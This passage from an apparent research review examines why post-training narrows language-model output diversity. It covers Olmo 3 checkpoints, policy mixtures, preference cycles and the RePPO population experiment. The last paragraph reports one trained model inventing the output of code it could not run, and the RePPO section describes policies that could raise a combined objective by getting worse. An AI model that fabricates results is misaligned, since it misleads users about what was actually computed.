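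DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that remained in the Instruct line, or 37%, and 4 of the 38 that remained in the Think line, or about 10%. Having less left to lose therefore explains only part of Think's smaller loss. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that after a narrow first stage, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model already writes, so DPO has little effect. They did not test this, and the two lines also used different preference data.

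### Why RL-Zero kept so much

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because this training changed the quality of the answers very little on most tasks. A model that differs little from the base model will keep most of its diversity. On GSM8K, the six RL-Zero versions answered between 50% and 61% of the problems correctly in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, while Think and Instruct each won 97% of such comparisons.

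The later of the two code versions, trained with reinforcement learning from the base model, did improve greatly on HumanEval, solving 67% of the problems in one attempt. Its programs overall were slightly more varied than the base model's, with an average distance of 0.439 against 0.411. But its correct programs were very similar to one another, with an average distance of 0.071, compared with 0.091 for the final Instruct model.

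### Data, method and size

The Olmo 3 lines show where diversity fell in two pipelines, but they do not separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. Think and Instruct differ in their teachers, in whether the examples contain reasoning, in the mix of tasks and in the starting checkpoint. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss of diversity mainly to its use of only two teachers, and advise developers to use more. This is plausible, but the named sources of the Instruct data are all models from one company, so the number of teachers may not be the cause. A direct test would train the same base model twice on the same prompts, once with answers from two models and once with answers from many.

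No checkpoint shows how the base model would have changed if it had been trained directly on the Instruct data, or with DPO but without supervised fine-tuning first. The supervised checkpoint is also normally the first to be prompted with a chat template, so the template could account for part of the diversity loss measured at that stage.

The final Think and Instruct models kept similar amounts of diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data affects when a model's diversity reaches its lowest point but not how low it falls. Two model lines are weak evidence for this, especially since both passed through the same low-diversity checkpoint. A pipeline that never used the Think data might have kept more diversity.

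All 13 checkpoints have 7 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues report that the loss of diversity from supervised fine-tuning increases with model size, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

### Switching off the reasoning

The Think models reason before they answer, which could itself push every attempt towards the same answer. The narrowing would then come from the output format. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the models had to answer directly.

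The average distance between final answers rose or fell by less than 0.06 on 12 of the 15 tasks. Accuracy fell sharply, for example by 32 percentage points on HumanEval. On GSM8K, the embedding distance between answers stayed the same, but the answers contradicted one another more often, probably because more of them were wrong.

Karouzos and colleagues write that diversity did not recover on any task. Their own scores for summaries don't support this.

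| Task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning | Wins against reference summaries, with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% and 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% and 50% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% and 74% |

For summaries of Reddit posts, switching off the reasoning restored 84% of the lost diversity but made the summaries much worse. Much of the variety may therefore come from poor summaries, and the study did not measure diversity among the good ones alone, so it is still unclear whether the reasoning format is the main cause of the narrowing in summaries. It is not the main cause in maths, code or opinions. The test also covers only final answers, so a model that reaches an answer by many different routes gets the same score as one that always takes the same route.

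### Wording spread out while meaning narrowed

The four measures give conflicting results about what happened to the Think model, and the conflict is clear on PRISM, the set of prompts about contested values.

| Measure | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final Think model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD (wording) | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mean embedding distance (meaning) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
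| Vendi Score | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| NLI diversity | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

During supervised fine-tuning, variety of wording tripled while variety of meaning fell by three quarters. An evaluator who used only EAD would have concluded that the model had become more diverse. Some of the rise in wording variety probably reflects less repetition within each answer, as on WritingPrompts.

On most tasks, the collapse is semantic and not lexical, as Karouzos and colleagues describe it. In the Think line, EAD rose on ten of the 15 tasks. It fell on the other five (XSum, GSM8K, algebra problems, and the two Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP), where the answers became more alike in both wording and meaning.

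### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

To estimate how much of the loss came only from removing errors, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks on which a program can check the answers. They computed the average distance twice, once over all 16 answers (Dₐ) and once over the correct ones (D_c), leaving out prompts with fewer than two correct answers. The loss then splits into two parts:

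total loss = Dₐ(base) − Dₐ(trained)

narrowing = D_c(base) − D_c(trained)

removed errors = total loss − narrowing

On GSM8K, for example, the distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model, a loss of 0.094. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a loss of 0.061. Narrowing therefore makes up 65% of the total loss. The table gives the same calculation for all six tasks, along with the shares stated in the study's text.

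| Task | All answers, base and Instruct | Correct answers, base and Instruct | Narrowing as a share of the loss | Share stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 and 0.154 | 0.333 and 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 and 0.057 | 0.119 and 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 and 0.078 | 0.135 and 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 and 0.069 | 0.196 and 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
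| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 and 0.101 | 0.145 and 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 and 0.093 | 0.123 and 0.091 | 10% | Under 10% |

The only large disagreement is on MBPP, where 38% is the share of the loss due to removed errors, so the text appears to have swapped the two parts. On five of the six tasks, then, most of the measured loss was narrowing among correct answers. For the Think model, the same calculation puts that share between 65% and 95% on those five tasks.

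HumanEval is the weakest case. The study gives the base model's HumanEval accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. If the lower figure is right, the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems in 16 attempts each, while Instruct solved nearly all of them. The two models' scores for correct programs would then come from largely different sets of problems.

Correct programs lost much more structural diversity on MBPP than on HumanEval. Karouzos and colleagues compared the programs' syntax trees, which represent the structure of code regardless of variable names. On MBPP, structural diversity fell from 0.927 in the base model to 0.590 in Think and 0.693 in Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.590 to 0.531 in Think, and Instruct was level with the base model at 0.593. In the text, the researchers contrast Think's HumanEval score with a much higher base-model score on MBPP,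 which exaggerates the difference because the two benchmarks contain different tasks.

The percentages also depend on how the method splits the loss. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct both before and after training, and only the correct ones become more alike. About a quarter of all pairs are two correct answers, so overall diversity falls by only a quarter as much as diversity among correct answers. The method would then attribute 400% of the loss to narrowing and −300% to removed errors. The diversity scores for correct answers are a safer measure. In the Instruct line, these fell on all six tasks, by between 26% on HumanEval and 70% on MBPP.

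This is consistent with Shypula and colleagues' finding that programs had higher effective diversity after preference optimisation, because effective diversity also rises when more answers pass.

### What the narrowing costs

Less variety among correct answers is a problem for users who sample several answers and keep the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. The comparison is skewed because Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve.

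A better comparison is between the Think model without reasoning and the maths version of RL-Zero, which both answered about 49% of algebra problems correctly in one attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied. Voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, against 7 for the Think model, and it solved 79% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, against 68%. The two models differ in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that variety makes repeated attempts more useful.

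Dang and colleagues observed a fall in pass@k during supervised fine-tuning, but Olmo 3's maths results do not show one. After the Think line's first stage, pass@16 rose from 76% to 79% on algebra and from 50% to 60% on geometry. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show such a fall, since a base model's rare correct solutions matter most when it has many more attempts.

On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate, because the most frequent answer is often the misconception that the question tends to elicit. More attempts do not help a policy that has concentrated on a wrong answer.

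### Several answers merged into one

A program can't check most answers that give advice or opinions, so the split into errors and narrowing does not apply to them. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity in such answers is harmless, because alignment removes unhelpful answers and combines the content of several useful ones into a single longer answer.

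Suppose there are four good points to make in answer to a question. A base model makes one of them at random in each answer, and an aligned model makes all four every time. Any measure of diversity between answers favours the base model, because the aligned model's answers are all the same. Yet someone who asks the aligned model once sees all four points, while someone who asks the base model four times sees an average of 2.7. Lake and colleagues call variety across answers distributional pluralism, and variety within one answer Overton pluralism.

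One study compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its Chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended questions from online forums, with five answers to each question. On the controversial questions, the average share of word stems that two answers had in common rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for Chat, and answers grew from 37 to 412 words. Long texts share more common words, so length could explain some of the rise, but not all of it, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged only 98 words and overlapped more, at 0.45.

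To check whether anything useful had been lost, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer to the 50 open-ended questions was and how fully a Chat answer covered it. Base answers with content missing from the Chat answer tended to be unhelpful. GPT-4 also sorted answers to the controversial questions by the side they took. Most base answers said yes or no, whereas the Chat model usually presented both sides and did so consistently across attempts.

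When prompted with examples of good answers and hints about the wording, the base model gave answers that were as close to the aligned model's as the aligned model's were to one another. This supports the idea that alignment mostly selects from what the base model could already write.

The evidence depends heavily on GPT-4's judgments, which may favor long, balanced answers over a short answer that argues an unusual position. Merging also makes answers less useful to a user who wants the best case for one side.

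Part of the loss on PRISM, where the final Think model's answers are 78% less varied in meaning than the base model's, could come from merging several positions into each answer. Embedding distances cannot show whether this happened, because they do not record which positions an answer contains. An evaluator could list the positions in each of the 16 answers and count how many different ones the set covers before and after training. If the answers become more alike but the total stays the same, the model has merged positions, whereas a lower total means it has dropped some.

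This explanation applies much less to stories, because a short story cannot follow five unrelated plots the way an answer to a political question can include five arguments. Think's stories were 63% less varied in meaning than the base model's, and making each story longer and more detailed would not bring back the missing plots.

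## When a mixture of policies can beat a selected one

As the eight-answer example showed, mixing equally good policies that favour different answers adds variety without lowering quality. If one policy is weaker, mixing lowers quality somewhat, and the developer has to weigh that loss against how much the policies' answers differ.

### Four ways to combine policies

If a mixture draws member i with probability wᵢ, its share, and that member writes the whole response, then the probability of a response y is the weighted average

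π_mix(y | x) = Σ wᵢ · πᵢ(y | x)

Developers can also average the models' parameters into one new model. The models must have the same architecture and usually share a starting point. The new model's response probabilities are generally not the average of the members', so developers must sample from it to measure its diversity. The same technique can merge an aligned model with its base model.

Another method runs every member at each step, raises the probability each member gives to a possible next token to the power of that member's share, multiplies the results across members, and rescales the products to sum to one. This favours tokens to which no member gives a very low probability. *MPO*, a paper on "Mixing Preference Optimization", combines policies trained for different objectives in this log-linear way, to balance the objectives without retraining.

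Routing sends each prompt to the policy expected to handle it best. This can raise quality, but repeated requests with the same prompt go to the same policy, so the outputs for that prompt are no more diverse than that policy would produce alone.

The table shows the difference for a prompt with three one-token answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80% | 1% | 19% |
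| Policy 2 | 1% | 80% | 19% |
| Equal mixture | 40.5% | 40.5% | 19% |
| Multiplied probabilities, equal shares | 24% | 24% | 52% |
| Routed to policy 1 | 80% | 1% | 19% |

Multiplying makes the compromise answer the most common one, although neither policy gives it often. The mixture keeps both favourites.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways to use policies trained on the preferences of different groups. A system can show several outputs side by side, distil them into a consensus statement, or pick the policy that matches a user's stated preference.

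In principle, a single policy could give every response the same probability as any mixture does. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to replace a distribution over policies with one averaged policy. A mixture is therefore useful when training has produced several different narrow policies but no single policy that matches their mixture.

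### The arithmetic of quality and diversity

The mean quality of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' mean qualities:

Q_mix = Σ wᵢ · Qᵢ

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so on a fixed score a mixture never beats its best member.

Diversity works differently. Two independent responses from the mixture come from policies i and j with probability wᵢwⱼ, so the mean distance between them is

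D_mix = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · wⱼ · dᵢⱼ

where dᵢᵢ is the mean distance between two responses from policy i, and dᵢⱼ the mean distance between a response from i and one from j.

Suppose two policies have qualities of 0.80 and 0.74, and each has an internal diversity of 0.20. With equal shares, a quarter of pairs come from the first policy, a quarter from the second and half from one of each. If the distance between the policies is 0.50, the mixture's diversity is

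0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.35

If the distance is only 0.22, diversity is 0.21. Mixing lowers quality by 0.03, to 0.77, in both cases, but it increases diversity greatly for the more distant pair of policies and barely at all for the closer pair.

| Share of the weaker policy | Quality | Diversity, policies 0.50 apart | Diversity, policies 0.22 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
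| 10% | 0.794 | 0.254 | 0.204 |
| 20% | 0.788 | 0.296 | 0.206 |
| 50% | 0.770 | 0.350 | 0.210 |
| 100% | 0.740 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Unequal shares are often better than equal ones. Giving the weaker policy 20% of responses achieves 64% of the possible diversity gain with only 40% of the quality loss at equal shares. When the policies are only 0.22 apart, mixing may not be worthwhile, because raising the selected policy's temperature slightly might well increase diversity from 0.20 to 0.21 while reducing quality by less than 0.03.

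When the policies in a mixture differ in internal diversity, the mixture can be more diverse than its most diverse member only if the distance between the policies is larger than that member's internal diversity. For example, if two policies have internal diversities of 0.40 and 0.10 and the distance between them is 0.30, an equal mixture has a diversity of 0.275, and no choice of shares gives more than 0.40.

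Adding policies to a mixture increases its diversity, but each adds less than the one before. If n equally weighted policies each have internal diversity d and every pair is D apart, the mixture's diversity is d/n + (1 − 1/n)D. With d = 0.20 and D = 0.50, the mixture's diversity is 0.35 for two policies, 0.425 for four and 0.47 for ten.

A large distance between policies can also be a bad sign, because broken answers tend to be far from good ones. Suppose the qualities of 0.80 and 0.74 are pass rates, and the distances above hold among passing answers. If pairs with a failed answer count as 0, the selected policy has an effective diversity of 0.80² × 0.20 = 0.128. The mixture has 0.207 when the policies are 0.50 apart. When they are 0.22 apart, it has only 0.124, so it is worse than the selected policy on both quality and effective diversity. The mixture breaks even on effective diversity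 when the policies are about 0.23 apart.

Nguyen and colleagues apply the two-source version of the formula to a group in which some people write with AI and others without. With an AI assistant that drew on multiple models and personas, several of their diversity curves peaked when only part of the group used it. The formula predicts such a peak when the two groups' answers are far enough apart. Adding measurements of the AI's own diversity and its distance from human answers cut the average prediction error from 0.031 to 0.022.

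A developer can use the same arithmetic to choose the shares. *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (Rezaei, Farnia and Li, 2024) observes that quality is linear in the shares and its diversity measure is quadratic, so standard software can find the best combination. Because the distances are unknown at first, the paper's algorithm estimates them while it generates samples, and gives a bonus to models it has tried less often. In one test, the best mixture of five image generators gave one of them a share of only 1%.

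### When selection has inflated the winner's score

The formula for mean quality uses true qualities, but developers have only test scores. The policy with the highest score probably benefited from some luck on the test, so its score tends to overstate its quality, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose quality is a pass rate, and the two policies with scores of 0.80 and 0.74 were each tested on a different set of 100 prompts. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.06, as large as the difference.

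Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect. Let the candidates' true qualities have a standard deviation of s, and let each score have an independent error with standard deviation e. The top score then exceeds the average score by

κ · √(s² + e²)

on average, where κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Only a share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real.

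| Candidates | True spread s | Test error e | Average lead on the test | Real part of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 points | 2 points | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 16 | 2 points | 2 points | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 2 points | 1 point | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |

The real part of the lead is never negative, so selection helps on average. The winner's curse alone therefore does not give an equal mixture a higher expected quality than the selected policy, but it does exaggerate how much quality is lost by using the mixture. In the first row, the loss appears to be 2.9 points but is only 1.5. If all the candidates are equally good, there is no loss. In a particular case, the selected policy may be worse than the average candidate, and then the mixture has higher quality.

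Hu and Tang measured score inflation in systems that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These systems reused the same items for many rounds, so choosing once among finished policies should normally inflate the score less.

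In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect for finished models on public leaderboards for 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the tasks, re-ranked the models, and measured how far each subset's winner scored above its own full-benchmark result. After scaling this gap down to match the full number of tasks, they estimated that the top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points.

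On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the correction lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Each came first in only about 30% of the resampled rankings, and Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 of 173 models. When a population contains several models this close in quality, mixing them loses little quality.

The simplest safeguard is to rescore the selected policy on prompts that weren't used to select it. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items removed the bias on average, though a single estimate of the improvement was still off by about 6 points. The mixture also needs rescoring on new prompts if the developer used the original scores to choose its members or their shares.

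### Different strengths and repeated attempts

The best policy overall may be weak on some kinds of prompt. Suppose policy 1 has a quality of 0.95 on maths and 0.65 on advice, while policy 2 has 0.60 on maths and 0.88 on advice. On a test split evenly between the two, they average 0.80 and 0.74, and an equal random mixture averages 0.77, as before. Routing each prompt to the stronger policy raises the average to 0.915.

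A random mixture can still beat the selected policy if users ask different questions from those in the test. If 80% of real prompts are requests for advice, policy 1 averages 0.71, policy 2 averages 0.82 and the mixture averages 0.77. The developer who chose policy 1 on the balanced test would have done better with the mixture, and better still with policy 2.

A mixture can also win when a system makes several attempts and keeps the best. Suppose one policy solves 60% of problems and another 55%, each always or never solving a given problem, and both solve the same 40%. One attempt from each solves

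60% + 55% − 40% = 75%

of problems. A second attempt from the better policy adds nothing here, so it remains at 60%. Drawing a policy at random for each of the two attempts solves 66% on average, because half the time both attempts come from the same policy. With a fixed number of attempts, it is better to divide them between the policies than to leave the division to chance.

Real policies often succeed on some attempts at a problem and fail on others. At the opposite extreme, where the better policy has a 60% chance on every problem, two attempts solve 1 − 0.4² = 84% of problems, which is more than 75%. The mixture must therefore beat the selected policy's score with the same number of attempts, not just its single-attempt score.

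The system also has to recognise a correct answer. If it picks between the two attempts at random, it solves 57.5% of problems, less than the better policy alone.

### Preferences that form a cycle

So far each response has had a fixed score, but raters' preferences may not be consistent with any set of scores. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 80%. If a policy always gives the same answer, raters will prefer one of the others most of the time. B is the single answer with the best worst case, since it still wins 40% of comparisons against A.

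Now let a policy give A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Counting identical answers as a tie worth 50%, its win rates are

against A: 1/3 × 50% + 1/2 × 40% + 1/6 × 80% = 50%

against B: 1/3 × 60% + 1/2 × 50% + 1/6 × 30% = 50%

against C: 1/3 × 20% + 1/2 × 70% + 1/6 × 50% = 50%

No answer beats this policy on average, whereas B and C would each beat a policy that gave every answer equal probability, 53% to 47%.

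At least a tenth of the raters must have circular preferences themselves, because the three percentages add up to 210. A consistent ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences, so if every rater had a consistent ranking, the percentages would add up to no more than 200.

Even when each rater's preferences are consistent, the majority preferences of the group can form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) gives the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

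A reward model cannot represent such a cycle. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the candidates in the data. In the example where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%, the averages are 40% for A and 55% for both B and C, if all pairs are equally common. Training with a small β would then almost eliminate A, even though A beats B. A policy that divides its answers equally between B and C loses to B 60% to 40%.

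### Maximal lotteries

The probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 are what social choice theory, the study of group decisions, calls a maximal lottery. This is a distribution over answers that does at least as well as any other distribution in head-to-head comparisons. To find one, define the margin

M(y, y′) = P(y beats y′) − P(y′ beats y)

and look for probabilities p such that the average margin against every answer is at least 0. This is the same as finding the best strategy in a two-player game where each player picks an answer and wins the margin. A maximal lottery always exists, and for a short list of answers a standard linear program finds it. With three answers in a cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins here are 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A, which gives A, B and C probabilities in the ratio 4 : 6 : 2.

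A developer can also treat whole policies as the options and measure how often each policy in the population beats each of the others. The lottery then gives each policy's share of the mixture.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the solution is a single answer, with no mixing, if and only if one answer beats every other. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so it gets all the probability despite the narrow margins.

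If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, a maximal lottery gives that answer every time, so it does not represent minorities in proportion to their size. Matching the raters' split, as Xiao and colleagues propose, would give the other answer 49% of the time. Anyone who wants minority views to appear needs an explicit aim such as matching the split.

It is unclear how often cycles arise in practice. Liu and colleagues assume that each rater draws a ranking at random from a model in which no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest. As the number of answers grows, the chance of at least one cycle then approaches 100%, and the chance that one answer beats all others approaches 0%. With three raters, the chance of such a winner falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. But the assumption fails for the many prompts where a few answers are clearly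 better than the rest.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles between whole models, using metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters rather than people. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. This is weak evidence that cycles are common, because the search covered every combination of three metrics out of six and every group of three models. It does show that the choice of a best model can depend on how an evaluator combines conflicting criteria.

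Sampling error can also create false cycles. With 1,000 comparisons, the estimate of a true 50% win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a few narrow majorities could easily form a cycle by chance.

Halpern and colleagues caution that although exact copies of an answer do not affect the lottery, slightly different versions can. This is a concern for language models because they produce many paraphrases.

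### Why self-play guarantees often hold for an average

A language model has too many possible responses for a linear program, so Nash learning from human feedback uses a game to train a policy to produce responses that raters prefer to an opponent's. At the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, the policy wins at least 50% of comparisons with any other policy.

In self-play, the opponent is the policy's own current version. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use an update, called SPPO, that makes a response more likely if it tends to beat the current policy:

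π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t))

where η sets the size of the step. When preferences form a cycle, this update keeps chasing a moving target. The table shows which answer gains most from three different positions in the example.

| Current policy | Win rate of A against it | Of B | Of C | Gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 48% | 44% | 72% | C |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 27% | 65% | 51% | B |
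| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 55% | 51% | 37% | A |

A policy that mostly answers A moves towards C, then B, then back to A. At these three points, it wins only 28%, 35% and 45% of comparisons against its strongest opponent. A system that picks one of the three versions at random for each response gives each answer a third of the time. This mixture wins at least 47% of comparisons against any opponent, so its worst-case win rate is higher than that of any single version.

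Theorem 4.1 in Wu and colleagues' paper covers this kind of mixture, the average of the policies from all T training rounds. It assumes that each round carries out the update perfectly. With η proportional to 1/√T, the gap between the strongest opponent's win rate against the average policy and the average policy's win rate against that opponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Halving the gap takes about four times as many rounds.

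The theorem gives no such guarantee for the policy from the final round, but the experimental results are for single fine-tuned models. One of these beat GPT-4 Turbo in 28.53% of comparisons after correcting for length. The results show that the method improves a model, but the experiments do not test the theorem's average policy.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the average in their self-play method. They also prove that one policy playing against itself is enough, so training does not require a separate opponent.

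### Guarantees for the final policy

Researchers looked for methods with last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, give as their main reason that using the average policy requires storing many versions of a large model. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, also object to running all the stored versions. This second objection applies to systems that average token probabilities at every step. A system that draws one version per response runs only that version, so the extra resources it needs are mainly for storing the models and keeping them ready for use.

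Most last-iterate methods damp the cycling by pulling the policy towards another policy. Nash-MD, an early method, uses an opponent whose probabilities are a product of the current policy's and the reference model's. Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes a KL penalty, which can differ from the equilibrium of the raters' preferences alone. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence but increases that difference.

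Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by moving the target of the pull, the "magnet", to the latest solution, then solving the game again. Zhou and colleagues instead make a provisional update, check which responses would beat the resulting policy, and use that information to make the real update.

| Method | Policy with the guarantee | Equilibrium it approaches |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average of all rounds | Original game |
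| Nash-MD | Final policy | Game with a KL penalty |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Final policy | Original game, after repeated moves of the magnet |
| EGPO | Final policy | Game with a KL penalty, or the original game at a slower rate |

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction between methods with a guarantee for the average policy and methods that add a local penalty to get a guarantee for the final policy. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses no penalty, but its result requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability. Such an equilibrium is unlikely for open-ended prompts, where many possible responses are nonsense and lose to any sensible answer.

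A guarantee for the final policy can also require more data than one for the average. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that when each player sees only the result of a comparison and not the opponent's choice, the best possible error after t rounds falls as t^(−1/2) for the average, but only as t^(−1/3) for the final strategy. The two rates are the same when players also see the opponent's choice. This is normally the case in preference training, because the system records both responses.

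*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) also achieves the best possible dependence on the number of options, apart from logarithmic factors. With d options, its method needs roughly d/ε² rounds to come within ε of equilibrium. Even with only 1,000 possible responses and an ε of 0.01, that is about 10 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Language models may need far fewer because they share what they learn between similar responses, but the theorem does not cover that case.

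In the A, B and C example, a final policy that reaches the equilibrium by itself gives the three answers with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Cyclic preferences are therefore a reason to give varied answers, but a developer who can train such a policy does not need to keep several models.

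## Experiments comparing populations of policies with a single policy

A population helps when its members are about equally good and answer differently, which follows from the arithmetic of mixtures. Several research groups have built populations of language models, but few have compared them with a single policy on equal terms.

### What a fair test needs

Training five policies takes about five times as much compute as training one. A developer could instead use that compute to train one policy for longer, so the population and the single policy should have the same training budget and generate the same total number of answers per prompt. The single policy should also be tested at several temperatures.

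The evaluator should choose the population's members, their checkpoints and their shares using prompts that do not appear in the test. Otherwise, the winner's curse will inflate the score more for whichever side had more candidates to choose from.

A fair test also needs a control population whose members differ only in their random seed. Suppose one policy has a diversity of 0.20, five policies trained with different seeds have a combined diversity of 0.24, and five policies trained to be different have 0.35. Using five policies instead of one accounts for 0.04 of the gain, and the diversity training accounts for the other 0.11. Without the control population, a researcher would attribute all 0.15 to the training method.

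People should rate both quality and diversity, because a reward model may miss a drop in quality that readers notice, and a diversity score may count differences that readers don't care about.

### Five adapters that repel one another

In October 2026, Hedayatian and colleagues introduced RePPO (Repulsive Population Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that trains several policies together and pushes them to differ from one another. The researchers applied it to two small base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, using populations of five policies, each an adapter on the same frozen model. They trained the policies on competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and without a KL penalty.

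The researchers chose four features of style in which the members should differ: Python code, explicit self-checking, mathematical notation, and layout such as lists and headings. An incorrect solution counts as neutral on all four, so a member can't look distinctive by writing wrong answers in an unusual style. The learning signal for each solution is

signal = A_correct + p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + p₃A₃ + p₄A₄

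Each A measures how far the solution exceeds what the member usually achieves in correctness or in one of the features. The weights p produce the repulsion. If a member uses slightly more lists than similar members do, its weight for lists becomes positive, and it learns to use even more. The researchers capped the overall size of the four weights at 0.5, while correctness always has a weight of 1.

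The researchers deliberately fixed that weight at 1 when they built RePPO from the scoring rule described earlier, which penalizes redundant pairs. With five identical policies, the original rule gives each policy's quality a weight of 1 − ½ × 4 = −1, so each policy could raise the total by getting worse. When the researchers kept the original weights in a simulated locomotion task, the average score fell to 0.

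The control population used the same code and settings with the repulsion switched off, so its members differed only in their seeds. The researchers chose checkpoints using 384 separate problems and tested them on 1,447 others, with eight solutions per problem from each member. They also gave the untrained base models five style instructions, in two versions.

| Base model | System | Accuracy in one attempt | Vendi Score of the members' styles | Solved at least once in 40 attempts |
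|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Base model | 0.320 | | 0.694 |
| Qwen3 | Base model with style instructions | 0.274 and 0.275 | 1.11 and 1.08 | 0.688 and 0.694 |
| Qwen3 | Five independent runs | 0.423 | 1.04 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3 | Five repelled runs | 0.413 | 1.85 | 0.715 |
| Granite | Base model | 0.233 | | 0.704 |
| Granite | Base model with style instructions | 0.163 and 0.194 | 1.01 and 1.03 | 0.681 and 0.700 |
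| Granite | Five independent runs | 0.560 | 1.03 | 0.793 |
| Granite | Five repelled runs | 0.550 | 2.57 | 0.791 |

Different seeds alone produced almost no spread in these four features. Repulsion raised the Vendi Score to 1.85 and 2.57, out of a possible 5, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A simple text classifier identified which repelled member had written a solution 82% of the time for Qwen3 and 81% for Granite, compared with 41% and 53% for the independent runs and 20% by chance.

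The Vendi Score here compares the five members' average styles, so it does not measure how much the answers to one prompt differ. Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were mostly in presentation. One test problem was to count the ways six girls and two boys can sit in a row if the boys sit together. All five Qwen3 members treated the boys as one block and multiplied 7! by 2. On a problem about the area of a triangle, four members used Heron's formula and one found the height with Pythagoras' theorem. That is a real difference in method, but with one solution per member it could easily be due to chance.

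The extra styles did not help the population solve more problems. With 40 attempts, the two kinds of population differed by about three problems out of 1,447, and which kind solved more depended on the base model. Some of the new behaviour was also useless. One Qwen3 member included Python code in 92% of its solutions and then made up the program's output, because it had no way to run code. The invented output matched what the code would print in only half the cases.

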